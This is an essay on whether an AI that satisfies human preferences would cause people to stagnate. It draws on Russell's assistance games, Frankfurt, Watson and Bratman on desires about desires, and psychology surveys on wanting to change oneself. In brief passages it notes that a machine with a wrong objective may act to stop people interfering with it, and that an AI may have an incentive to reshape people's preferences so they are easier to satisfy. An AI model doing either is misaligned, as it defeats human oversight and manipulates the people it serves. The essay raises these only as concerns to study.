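# The desire for self-improvement as a defence of preference-satisfying AI

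## The worry about stagnation and the reply that people want to grow

Some critics expect people to become comfortable and stop developing if artificial intelligence (AI) systems give them what they want. The self-improvement defence is that people also want to learn, grow and meet challenges, so a system that served all their preferences would protect their growth as well as their comfort. "Self-improvement" here means people improving themselves, not AI systems doing so.

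A preference-satisfying AI is an AI system whose only aim is to bring about what people prefer. Stagnation is a lasting halt in people's growth in skill, knowledge or character while they keep getting what they want. Someone who takes a summer off has not stagnated in this sense, and neither has someone who is too poor to go to school.

### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a detailed proposal for a preference-satisfying AI. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he attacked what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a wrong objective may act to stop people from interfering with it.

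Russell restates the three principles of his alternative in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The principles work together in what Russell calls an assistance game. A person and a machine both act to raise the person's payoff, which in the basic version the person knows and the machine does not. The machine begins with a probability for each set of preferences that the person might have. Whenever the person does something, the machine revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

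P(preferences | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preferences) × P(preferences)

The machine gives more weight to preferences that would have made the observed behaviour likely. A person reaching for the off switch is also evidence of what they prefer, and Russell cites a result that a machine uncertain about human preferences in this way has no incentive to stop them.

Preferences in Russell's sense cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last third of his book, describes his test as which life someone would pick if they could watch films of all the whole lives open to them. The summary also includes the objection that there are far too many possible lives for any person or computer to compare. The breadth of the definition still matters because the defence depends on it. A wish to be a competent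 programmer by thirty is a preference about how a life goes, so a machine built on the three principles has to count it.

### How such a machine might enfeeble people

The worry about stagnation applies even if the machines work as intended. Robert Wiblin described it at the start of *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, his 2020 interview with Russell for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Once machines outdo people at every task, people may hand every task over to them. Children who never expect to need a job then have little reason to become sharp and well informed, and it is unclear how they would work out what they want the machines to do. In its notes to the episode, 80,000 Hours compared people in that position to lazy children in the care of machines.

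This loss would be self-reinforcing, because a preference-satisfying AI acts on people's preferences, and people who understand little of the world have a poor basis for forming them.

Stagnation comes partly from lack of practice. Ess (2025) counts moral judgement, problem-solving and the capacity to learn as virtues, meaning abilities that people must cultivate and practise to exercise well. If he is right, someone who hands a problem to an AI loses some of the practice that would have helped them with the next one, and some of their ability to learn from it.

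Russell's own concern is that people will lose the motive to learn. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and he thinks they did so because they had to. He illustrates life without that pressure with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which everyone is comfortable, nobody has useful work, and people pass the time with online lectures. Russell calls such a future a disaster and lists it alongside nuclear war and climate change.

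In this account, people who hand over a task make no obvious mistake, since they get what they wanted and the task is probably done better than they would have done it. A machine that served those wants more accurately would only speed up stagnation, unless people also want to grow.

### The shoelace reply

Russell thinks it is. Asked about his first principle, he told 80,000 Hours that "human beings in the long run do not want to be enfeebled", and that they do not want to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own capabilities and autonomy. Because this is a preference, a machine whose only objective is to realise preferences must respect it. A properly designed machine would therefore help only in ways that preserve human autonomy, and would sometimes refuse outright: "You have to tie your shoelaces yourself." Parents do the same, he said, when it is time for a child to work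 something out alone.

Wiblin found the image "interestingly patronizing", and Russell largely agreed. He said that people are not the children of machines and do not want to be. If anything, they are the parents, since they are supposed to be in charge. He knew of no relationship in nature or in human society that would serve as a model. That concession is enough to reject the metaphor, but the argument depends on the claim about what people want in the long run, which the concession does not affect.

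Taken literally, though, Russell's remark is too weak to support the self-improvement defence. A person who does not want to be enfeebled wants to keep the abilities they have, but they could do that and still stagnate by never learning anything new. The defence also needs the claim that people want to gain abilities. In the same interview, Russell said that he had no solution to the enfeeblement problem, and he feared that curiosity itself might decay once learning had no practical use.

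### A student at eleven at night

Suppose a student in her first term of a programming course has told her friends and her AI assistant that she wants to be able to program. At eleven at night, with an assignment due the next morning and her own attempt still crashing, she asks the assistant for the finished code.

Her *stated aspiration* is what she says she wants to become or be able to do, in this case to program. Her *momentary want* is what she wants when she chooses, whether or not it fits her longer-term aims, and at eleven o'clock she wants the finished code. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from her choices. If she takes the finished code on nine nights out of ten, the observer will infer that she prefers a completed assignment to an hour of practice. The observer will infer the opposite if she closes the assistant and hunts for the bug until one in the morning,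 although she may have wanted the code just as badly.

On the shoelace reply, the assistant should sometimes withhold the code and perhaps offer a hint. Russell's third principle makes this harder to justify, because her request is behaviour and so counts as evidence that she prefers to have the code. Russell avoids this problem by distinguishing what people do from what they prefer. His example is that people are on course to make much of the Earth uninhabitable by burning fossil fuels, although they don't prefer that outcome. He thinks AI systems could help them notice the discrepancy and change what they do.

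The third principle can accommodate this as long as behaviour includes more than tonight's request. The student also gave evidence of what she wants when she enrolled on the course and told the assistant her aim. Russell counts even novels as evidence of what people in general value. The assistant may well conclude that she has both desires. It can use Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each desire is, but the rule doesn't determine which to serve when she has both and the assistant can serve only one.

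In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study mainly by researchers at Google, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) count the balance between users' short-term wishes and their long-term well-being among the most important open questions in assistant design. They warn that an assistant with access only to users' revealed preferences, and not their ideal ones, may satisfy immediate goals at the expense of well-being, especially where a company profits from quick gratification. They also worry that an assistant that always flatters and pleases would limit its users' chances to grow, though they add that not every user needs to want an assistant for self-improvement.

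Two years later Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, described assistants that still tend to favour what users want in the moment. They trace this to training, in which human raters compare answers and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This favours answers that please someone within a single session. Regret, or progress towards a goal, shows up days or weeks later, and developers rarely measure it. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode designed for long-term well-being, and they suggest letting users choose among roles. A concierge would give the student her code, a collaborator would think the problem through with her, and a coach would challenge her. Their main concern is personal advice and life guidance, but the student faces the same conflict between immediate wants and longer-term goals.

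An assistant that has learned mainly from such ratings is not a preference-satisfying AI in Russell's sense, because it serves only a small part of what its users prefer. Its faults therefore do not refute the self-improvement defence, which concerns a system that serves all of a person's preferences. They do show that a company can build a popular assistant that falls far short of that.

### The five claims

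Written out in full, the defence rests on five claims:

1. Desires to improve have a claim to prevail over momentary wants when the two conflict.
2. People hold such desires, strongly enough and for the right things.
3. An AI system can tell these desires from momentary wants.
4. Acting on these desires produces real growth.
5. These desires last under the AI's care.

These five claims are supposed to show that a preference-satisfying AI would not cause stagnation. The conclusion depends on all five, as the student's case shows. If any one of them is false, she can still end up unable to program, even if the other four are true.

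Suppose that desires to improve have no special priority, and that the assistant has identified both the student's desire to learn and her desire for the code. It might then follow whichever desire is more intense, which at eleven at night is the desire for the code. A defender could use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's hierarchy, in which people have desires about their own desires, to argue that the wish to improve might have a higher standing. Russell's films of whole lives suggest a simpler argument, that the ability to program would matter to her for decades and the finished assignment for a day. The defender needs some such argument because having both desires does not rank one above the other.

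Even if we grant the ranking, her desire may be too weak. She may like the thought of being a programmer but be unwilling to give up one evening for it. Or she may want something related, such as the course certificate, which finished code would help her get. An assistant that faithfully served a desire for the certificate would have no reason to teach her anything. The second claim therefore has to specify both how strong the desire is and what it is for. It also has to hold for many people and many skills, or the defence will apply only to a few enthusiasts.

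The assistant may also misread the student. A working programmer who wants to save an hour could type exactly the same request, and an assistant that cannot tell the two apart will either do the learner's work or obstruct the professional. There is some hope of telling them apart. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reported that laboratories were teaching robots to infer preferences that people had never put into words, though one of the researchers, Dorsa Sadigh, described the work as "first attempts at formalizing the problem". The student presents a different difficulty from unstated preferences, because she has voiced two conflicting wishes.

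Even an assistant that correctly recognises a student's wish to learn programming, and sides with it, might fail to teach her. Guided by that wish, she might work through its hints every night, enjoy the work and feel that she is improving. She might then find, in an exam without the assistant, that she cannot write a loop. This failure could go unnoticed for a long time. Gabriel and colleagues point out that as people adapt to an assistant, it may become hard to tell whether it has improved their lives or they have merely adjusted their behaviour to it.

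The remaining possibility is that everything works for a year and then the student stops caring about learning to program, because nobody she knows programs any more and the aim has come to seem quaint. A machine that serves her current preferences would then write her code for her, and by its own standard it would do nothing wrong. It would be worse if the machine had caused the change. It might have an incentive to do so, because a student who wants only finished code is much easier to satisfy than one who wants to be able to program. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that designers must make sure AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

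If one of the claims failed, she might still keep learning because her university set examinations on paper or an employer tested her before hiring her. But that growth would not come from the AI satisfying her preferences, so it would not support the defence, which is that satisfying them is enough.

Each claim can also hold for only some people or some skills, and modest doubts about each add up. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). The true figure could be higher, because the claims are probably not independent. For example, a student who badly wants to program will practise more and talk about it more, which gives the assistant better evidence of her aim and makes the aim more likely to last.

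## Desires about desires and their claim to come first

The self-improvement defence starts from the claim that a desire to improve should prevail over a momentary want when the two conflict. The best-known argument for ranking one desire above another comes from Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt held that persons differ from other creatures because they have desires about their own desires. Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in *Free Will* next to his own criticism of it. Frankfurt wanted to explain what a person is and what free will is. A defender who borrows his hierarchy of desires must also show that it settles which of a person's desires someone else should satisfy.

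### Frankfurt's hierarchy

A first-order desire is a desire for something other than one's own desires, such as to rest or to speak Spanish. Frankfurt uses "want" so broadly that people can want a thing without feeling drawn to it, without knowing that they want it, or while wanting something incompatible far more. So even if we know that the student wants to practise programming, we can predict little about what she will do tonight.

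Frankfurt defines a person's will as their effective first-order desire, the one that moves them "all the way to action". This differs from an intention, because someone can firmly intend to do one thing and then do another when a rival desire proves stronger. If the student takes the finished code at eleven o'clock, her will is then to have the code, however sincerely she had planned to find the bug herself.

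A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts with psychotherapy and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to feel some inclination to take the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he could not take it if the craving came. Someone who gave him the drug might satisfy none of his desires.

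Most people who wish for a different desire want it to govern what they do, not just to experience it. A second-order volition is a desire to be moved to act by a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be effective. He must already have some desire to concentrate, because a desire he lacked could not move him. The physician, who wants only to experience a desire for the drug, need not already have one.

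Frankfurt treats second-order volitions as essential to being a person, and he calls a creature without them a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and some adults may be too. A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act. One objection, from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, is that this use of "person" is a bit stipulative, since most of us would still count an adult with no such volitions as a person.

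Frankfurt then compares three drug addicts who share an irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win, but it never does. By taking sides he makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own", so he can intelligibly say the craving moves him against his will, even though the craving is his too. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he does not care which of them wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. He lacks free will, because the craving would move him whatever he wanted his will to be. Frankfurt still thinks he takes the drug freely, since he has the will he wants, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

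The student could be like any of the addicts, except that she can resist her temptation. If she takes the code but wishes her desire to practise had won, she is like the unwilling addict, and this is the case that suits the defence. If she is glad to be someone who lets a machine do her coursework, she is like the willing addict, and her second-order volition favours the code.

Frankfurt's own qualifications weaken the support that the hierarchy gives to self-improvement. He writes in a footnote that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. A person may form them capriciously, and they need not reflect a moral view. He also allows that a person's second-order desires can conflict. Someone who cannot resolve such a conflict risks having no second-order volition, and an assistant would then have none to put first.

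### Wanting to know Spanish and wanting to want to study

Defenders of self-improvement can easily confuse wanting a skill, such as knowing Spanish, with wanting a motive, such as a desire to study. A person's desire to know Spanish is a first-order desire, even if it lasts for decades and matters more to her than almost anything else.

The desire to know Spanish is distinct from the desire to be keen on studying. If a pill gave people fluent Spanish overnight, it would satisfy someone who wanted only to know the language. Someone who also wanted to be keen on studying would still be as lazy as before. A person can also want the keenness without wanting the knowledge. A man who admires scholars may wish he had their appetite for study and not care whether he ever learns Spanish or Greek.

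People who want to want to study Spanish often do so because they want to know the language. Such a learner knows that if she were keener, she would study more and learn it. Her second-order desire is then only a means, and it would lapse if she found an easier way to learn.

Frankfurt's hierarchy does not rank a first-order desire above others just because it is long-term. When a learner watches television instead of studying, the desire to watch and the desire to know Spanish are both first-order. A defender can still argue that knowing Spanish will matter to her for far longer. But that argument does not need the hierarchy, and it does not always favour growth, since a wish to own every stamp from a certain country can also last a lifetime.

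Second-order desires can be as brief as any whim. After watching a film about mountaineers, someone may spend the evening wishing that he wanted to climb. The programming student has told her assistant only that she wants to be able to program, which is a first-order desire. If she said that she wished she were less tempted to ask for answers, she would be expressing a second-order desire.

### Watson's objection

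In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) raises the standard objection to Frankfurt by asking why anyone must care about their second-order volitions. These volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

At eleven o'clock the student wants the code and wants to practise, and she wants to act on the desire to practise. She may also wish she could let an assignment go for once, as her more relaxed friends do, and so want to act on the desire for the code. She then has a second-order desire in favour of each first-order desire. If she does not care which second-order desire prevails, she is what Watson calls a wanton with respect to her second-order volitions.

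A third-order desire could break the tie, but the same question would arise about that desire, and then about a fourth. Frankfurt wrote that the series has no theoretical limit and that only common sense, and perhaps fatigue, stops people from continuing it. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in a passage that *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces, suggests that three levels above the first is a realistic limit for most people. His example is a smoker who prefers his preference for not wanting to smoke over his preference for smoking.

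The problem remains even if people can form only so many levels of desires about desires. If a desire gets its authority from a higher desire that endorses it, a person's highest desire has no authority, because nothing endorses it. If the highest desire can have authority without endorsement, a first-order desire might too, and the defender has to explain where that authority comes from.

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has made a decisive commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. Asked whether he wants to want to concentrate, he can properly reply that the question does not arise. Watson calls this reply either lame or self-defeating. If being decisive only means refusing to go higher, it is arbitrary. If commitment gives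 a desire its authority, then the levels do not explain that authority, because a person could just as well commit herself to learning to program as to a desire to learn.

Watson also thinks that Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. People who deliberate usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, including courses they may not yet desire. The student judges that learning to program is worth an evening, and so she comes to want to practise. Her second-order volition, wanting that desire to be the one she acts on, is a by-product of the same judgement about programming.

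This objection damages the simplest version of the defence, in which the desire to improve comes first because it is a desire about other desires. It leaves open whether some desires have authority for another reason, and philosophers have proposed at least three such reasons.

### Wholeheartedness, values and policies

*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) notes that Frankfurt developed his idea further in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared commitment to checking a sum. A careful person who has added up a column of figures twice could keep checking for ever, but it is not arbitrary for her to stop if she believes she would get the same result. Similarly, a commitment is decisive when the person making it believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. She is wholehearted when she endorses one desire and no longer considers endorsing its rival.

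Wholeheartedness gives a principled place to stop, but it can attach to any desire. The willing addict is wholehearted about the drug, and a man who has thought about it and is entirely content to spend his life on a sofa is wholehearted about comfort. Many people are also ambivalent about self-improvement, and Frankfurt's account gives their desire to improve no special authority until they resolve that ambivalence.

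Watson's alternative relies on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. He takes this distinction from Plato, who thought reason was itself a source of motivation. On the rival view, which Watson associates with David Hume, reason only works out how to get what a person already wants. Watson explains the contrast in terms of decision theory. A decision-maker assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Reason does this calculation on both views, but only on Plato's does it also set the initial values.

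Some desires have no place among those values. A squash player who is losing badly may have a sudden desire to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing to be said for doing so, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. In other cases a person values what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. Watson describes a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him and still regards giving up sex as a loss. Watson contrasts him with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees no loss in denying them.

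The student is more like the contented celibate than the squash player. The finished code would bring her a mark and some sleep, and she values both. On Watson's account, her desire for the code deserves some weight, in proportion to how much she values the mark and the sleep, however urgent the desire feels at eleven o'clock.

Watson calls the considerations behind a person's all-things-considered judgements her valuational system, and the considerations that move her to act her motivational system. On his account, free agents can act on their values. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, calmly and without deceiving herself, as belonging to a good and defensible life. She can reject some of these from the standpoint of others, but she has no standpoint from which to reject them all at once. He thinks this explains why her values represent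 her own point of view.

He admits that this picture is partly a fiction, because few people have a worked-out conception of the good. He also describes two ways in which a want can pass for a value. First, a strong desire may affect someone's judgement while it lasts. At eleven o'clock the student sincerely believes that this assignment teaches nothing, but at breakfast she disagrees. Second, a person raised to think that divorce is wrong may feel guilty about the idea and call it wicked, although on reflection they see no reason to stay married. The same doubt applies to stated aspirations. A student whose parents always told her that idle people are worthless may call self-improvement valuable but, on reflection, value very little of it.

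Watson may not have moved far from Frankfurt. The philosopher David Lewis later proposed that to value something is just to want to want it. If Lewis is right, Watson's values are second-order desires, and Watson's own objection applies to them. Watson conceded in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987) that people sometimes stand fully behind a choice they do not judge to be best. His account also fits poorly with what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, in which someone is still learning to value a thing and cannot yet say what is good about it.

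Michael Bratman looks for authority in intentions. In "Valuing and the Will" (2000) and related papers, he starts from the fact that people have plans and policies as well as desires. A policy is a general intention for recurring situations, such as to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. A self-governing policy concerns how one will treat one's own desires when deciding what to do. The student would have one if she had decided that, in this course, she would not treat wanting to be finished as a reason to ask for the answer.

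Bratman can reply to Watson that such a policy is more than another competing desire, because it organises a person's conduct over time in a way that ordinary desires do not. People keep their policies stable, try to make them consistent with each other, and use them to connect what they do this week with what they do next month. Bratman argues that because a person lives through time, the attitudes that organise her life over time have a special claim to represent where she stands. He adds that she must be satisfied with the policy, which roughly means that no other policy of hers conflicts with it.

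Of the three proposals, Bratman's gives an assistant the clearest guidance, because a policy settles how to treat a momentary want. But it covers the fewest people, because someone who vaguely hopes to improve has a desire, and perhaps a value, but no policy. A person can also adopt a policy of avoiding effort as easily as a policy of self-improvement.

### When the disowned desire is the better one

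Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman all look for authority in some reflective attitude. But in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that people can be at their best when they act against what they reflectively endorse. Her chief example is Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery and believes, as his society has taught him, that this is theft. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he cannot do it, and he blames himself for being weak and wicked.

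In Frankfurt's terms, Huck wants to be moved by his desire to do what he thinks is right, and he disowns the desire that makes him protect Jim. Arpaly thinks the desire he disowns is more than sympathy that happened to point the right way, which is how some readers treat it. On her reading, Huck has come to see Jim, after weeks together on the river, as a person with hopes and fears like his own. He responds to that fact when he protects Jim, although he could not state it as a reason. She concludes that he deserves credit for protecting Jim.

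Arpaly has another example, closer to self-improvement. Emily has always judged that she ought to take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she is in the programme she becomes restless and sad, and eventually she leaves, thinking that she has given in to a mood. But the programme suits neither her talents nor her character, and her unhappiness is a response to this. Arpaly argues that Emily acts more rationally in leaving than she would by following her best judgement. An assistant that always sided with her stated ambition would have kept her in the programme.

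A defender can answer that these cases concern what is right or rational, whereas a preference-satisfying AI aims only at what people prefer. This answer works better for Huck than for Emily. If Emily left because she cared about things the programme denied her, her reluctance was a better guide to her preferences than her plan was. The programming student's reluctance may be ordinary tiredness or the first sign that she would be happier studying history. An assistant cannot work out which it is from her second-order volition, since she would have it in either case.

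### Preferences among preferences

Economists and decision theorists have described the same conflicts with rankings. Richard Jeffrey did so in "Preference among Preferences", which The Journal of Philosophy (1974) published in July of that year. In Jeffrey's decision theory people have preferences between propositions, that is, between things that might be true. "The student prefers a hint to the code" is itself something that might be true, so she can have a preference about it. If C is the proposition that she gets the finished code and H the proposition that she works from a hint, her position at eleven o'clock is:

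C is preferred to H

(H preferred to C) is preferred to (C preferred to H)

These two lines compare different things, so they do not contradict each other, but they may still be hard to combine. Suppose she cares about her preferences only because of what they lead her to do tonight. Preferring the hint would lead her to take the hint, which she ranks below the code, so she should be glad that she prefers the code. To hold both lines, she must care about something besides tonight's outcome. She might care about what kind of student she is. Or she might expect a taste for hints to change a hundred later evenings, and want those evenings to go differently even though she wants the code now.

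In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) used rankings of rankings to criticise his own discipline. Economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do, and describe what he chooses. Sen doubted that one ordering could do all this, and wrote that a person who had no use for the distinctions between these roles must be "a bit of a fool". He proposed writing down several orderings for the same person and then ranking the orderings themselves. He had morality mainly in mind, but the method works equally well for the student.

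| Ranking of the options | Best | Middle | Worst | Where she places this ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she acts on at eleven at night | Finished code | Hint | No help | Third |
| The one she would like to act on | Hint | No help | Finished code | First |
| The strictest one, which she associates with her instructor | No help | Hint | Finished code | Second |

An assistant that follows her choices gives her the code, while one that acts on the ranking she places first gives her a hint. She may instead put both of the other rankings above the one she acts on at night but be unable to choose between them. The assistant can then infer that she would like the code to come last, but not whether she would like a hint or no help.

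The table shows that she would rather act on one ranking than another, but not how much this matters to her compared with the mark or with sleep. Sen's method therefore does not settle her conflict, although it describes it exactly.

*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji 2025) gives a more recent formal model, in which preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one had it. Jun Hyun Ji distinguishes this from wanting to have certain desires. In his example, a woman finds the dishes unwashed. She may mind that they are dirty, that her husband chose not to wash them, or that he would dislike washing them even if he did it willingly. Only the complaint about his choice concerns a preference in Ji's sense.

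Ji values the act of choosing option x from a menu A as

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v measures how good each option is by the person's ideal ranking, and r(A) is the option on the menu against which she judges her choice. Let the student's ideal value be 6 for a hint and 1 for the code, and let her judge herself against the code, because that is what she would expect to take. Choosing the hint when both are available is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If only the hint is available, it becomes its own point of comparison and choosing it is worth 6 − 6 = 0. She ends up with the hint both times, but she can take pride in it only when she could have had the code. If people care about choosing in this way, an assistant cannot serve their second-order preferences merely by delivering the outcome they would ideally choose.

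Ji also points out that second-order preferences are hard to observe, because people nearly always care about outcomes as well. The student may take the hint because she approves of working from hints, or because she expects the exam to be difficult.

### Adding desires up and putting some first

Suppose that an assistant somehow knows all of the student's desires and can measure their strengths on one scale. It could treat her second-order volition as one more desire and add its strength to the side it supports. Or it could give the volition priority, so that the first-order desire she wants to win always wins, regardless of the strengths. In the table below, her desire to be able to program and her volition that this desire should win each have a strength of 3, and only the strength of her desire for the finished code varies.

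| Night | Desire for the code | Total on the side of the hint | Assistant that adds strengths | Assistant that gives priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Hint | Hint |
| The night before the deadline | 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Code | Hint |
| The night before the deadline, with a high fever | 20 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Code | Hint |

The assistants behave differently on the night before the deadline, when the student is most tempted and presumably most needs protection. Russell's assistance game is compatible with either assistant, because it represents the person's payoff as a single number, and someone has to decide how a desire about desires affects that number.

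Adding gives every desire some weight, but it gets some cases wrong. If the physician's wish to crave the drug counted in favour of giving it to him, a strong enough wish would lead an assistant to do so even though he does not want the drug. Of the second-order desires, the assistant would need to count only volitions, and even then it might count the same reason twice. Watson observed that a person's reasons for doing something are also her reasons for wanting the desire to do it to prevail. If the student wants to practise because programming is useful, and wants that desire to win for the same reason, the 3 + 3 in the table may count that reason twice. If it is counted once, the total for practising on an ordinary evening is 3, and the assistant that adds strengths gives her the code every night.

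Strict priority fails on the night of the fever because even a mild wish to be more diligent would override any first-order desire, however urgent, and few people who want to be diligent want that. A compromise is to multiply the strength of the volition by some factor k before adding it. The hint then outweighs the code on the night before the deadline if k is greater than about 1.7, since 3 + 3k must be greater than 8. With k = 2, the student gets a hint on that night (9 against 8) and the code when she is ill (9 against 20). These results look sensible, but Frankfurt's theory gives no reason to set k at 2, and a designer who picked the number would be deciding how diligent she ought to be.

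Watson's account offers a better basis for a ranking. The assistant would ask how much she thinks each outcome is worth when she is calm, rather than weigh the strength of her desires. On the night before the deadline, she would probably say that learning matters more than one mark. If she had a fever, she would say that she should go to bed, without feeling she had betrayed her ambition. Her considered judgement, which already accounts for urgency, would then take priority.

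The claim that desires to improve should prevail is defensible in a more modest form, in which priority goes to whatever a person values on reflection. For many people at many times, that will include learning something difficult. But if someone values ease on reflection, an assistant following this principle should provide ease. The principle gives growth no advantage of its own, so the defence depends more heavily on what people actually value.

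### A paradox about desires and welfare

Many people who find preference-satisfying AI attractive also assume that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Certain desires about one's own desires pose a problem for this theory. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, calls its simplest version actualist preferentism, because it counts the desires people actually have, not those they would have if they thought more clearly. On this version, a person's welfare at a given moment is the total intensity of her desires that are satisfied then, minus the total intensity of those that are frustrated. Only her intrinsic desires count, which are those she does not hold merely as a means to something else.

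Skow traces the problem to Fred Feldman. In the example, a man's desires for things like cold beer and warm weather are mostly frustrated, so they contribute −6 to his welfare. He also has an intrinsic desire, with intensity 10, to be badly off, meaning to have welfare below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is above zero, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is below zero, so the desire is satisfied. The contradiction arises because the theory defines welfare by satisfied desires, which turns a desire about his welfare into a desire about his desires, including itself.

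One reply is that nobody can have such a desire. On a common view, desiring something means being disposed to act to bring it about, and what this man would be trying to bring about cannot be consistently described. Perhaps he really wants all his ordinary desires to go unmet, which is a coherent desire. Skow finds this reply strained. He imagines a philosophically educated man, full of self-loathing, who has the concept of welfare but no idea which theory of it is correct, and who wants his own welfare to be negative. It is hard to deny that he wants this. Accepting the reply would also mean ruling out combinations of ordinary desires. If A's only desire is for B to do well, and B's only desire is for A to do badly, the same contradiction follows.

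Skow's own solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees, from 1 for full satisfaction to −1 for full frustration. The man's welfare is then 10r − 6, where r is the degree to which he gets his wish to be badly off. One simple rule sets r equal to his welfare divided by −20, so that he gets more of his wish the worse off he is. Both equations hold when his welfare is −4 and r is 0.2, since 10 × 0.2 − 6 = −4. He can therefore be moderately badly off, with his wish partly satisfied, without contradiction.

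Few people want to be badly off, and the student's wish that her desire to practise should win creates no paradox because it refers to one particular desire. A preference-satisfying AI can also avoid the self-loathing man's paradox if its designers do not equate welfare with satisfied preferences. The AI can then assess how well off he is separately from whether his desires are satisfied.

A related puzzle comes closer to the self-improvement defence. People who fear a life of ease sometimes say that they do not want to get everything they want. Taken literally, this means they want at least one of their desires to go unmet. Suppose an AI has satisfied every other desire of such a person. If it satisfies this one too, none of her desires is unmet, so this one is not satisfied after all. If it leaves this one unsatisfied, one of her desires is unmet, which is what she wanted. The AI therefore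 cannot satisfy everything she wants. It can satisfy this desire only by leaving another unmet, though a trivial one would do, such as her wish for a different brand of coffee. Most people who talk this way actually have a first-order desire to struggle with particular things that are worth the struggle, like a language or a piece of code.

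## What people say they want to become and what they do

The self-improvement defence works only if people want growth enough to choose it over something easier. Psychologists have asked thousands of people whether they would like to be different, mostly in personality. They have also tested how far changing people's intentions changes their behaviour, and economists have studied the gap between intention and action in gym memberships and film rentals.

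### How many people want to change

Most of the surveys use the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Wanting to be more conscientious is close to what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire, since being conscientious partly means wanting to get on with one's work.

*You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier surveys in which people rated how much they wanted each trait to change. About 85–95% wanted to move towards the socially desirable end of each trait. In *Goals to change personality traits* (Hudson and Roberts, 2014), 87% of those surveyed wanted to be more extraverted and 95% more conscientious. Such wishes are slightly more common among the young, but people still report them well into late adulthood.

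On a rating scale, people can easily agree that they could be a little more organised. When researchers instead asked people an open question, whether they would like to change anything about their personality, about two-thirds named something. Robinson and colleagues (2015) found that between 56% and 72% of college students had a goal to change on a given trait. Emily Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, cites a 2016 study in which 78% wanted more of at least one Big Five trait. That figure is hard to reconcile with 85–95% wanting to change on every trait, so the answer probably depends a good deal on how researchers put the question, though even the lowest of these figures is a majority.

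These surveys are only indirect evidence for the defence, because a personality trait is not a skill. Someone who wants to be more outgoing may have no wish to learn programming or Spanish. The traits most relevant to learning are conscientiousness, which helps people keep at hard work, and openness, which includes curiosity.

### What they want to change

People mostly want more of the traits they lack. Hudson and colleagues describe this as true of all of the Big Five personality traits, but *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* later reviewed the research and reported that the pattern varied by trait. People low in extraversion, emotional stability or conscientiousness were much more likely to want more of that trait. The tendency was weak for agreeableness and absent for openness.

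The result for openness is a problem for the defence. Incurious people were no more likely than curious people to want to be more open, yet they are the people a comfortable life with AI would most easily leave unchanged. The surveys did not test whether the same holds for one person over time. If it does, the loss of curiosity that Russell fears would not itself make someone want it back.

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Sun and Goodwin had 800 participants rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also had 958 people who knew the participants well rate the same traits and say how much they wanted the participants to change. Both groups wanted less change in the moral traits of honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for current trait levels, so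 it cannot just be that most people are already honest. The acquaintances' answers also make it less likely that participants were just flattering themselves.

Other findings in the review are consistent with this. People low in honesty and humility were no keener than others to become more honest and humble. People higher in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, tended to want still more of it.

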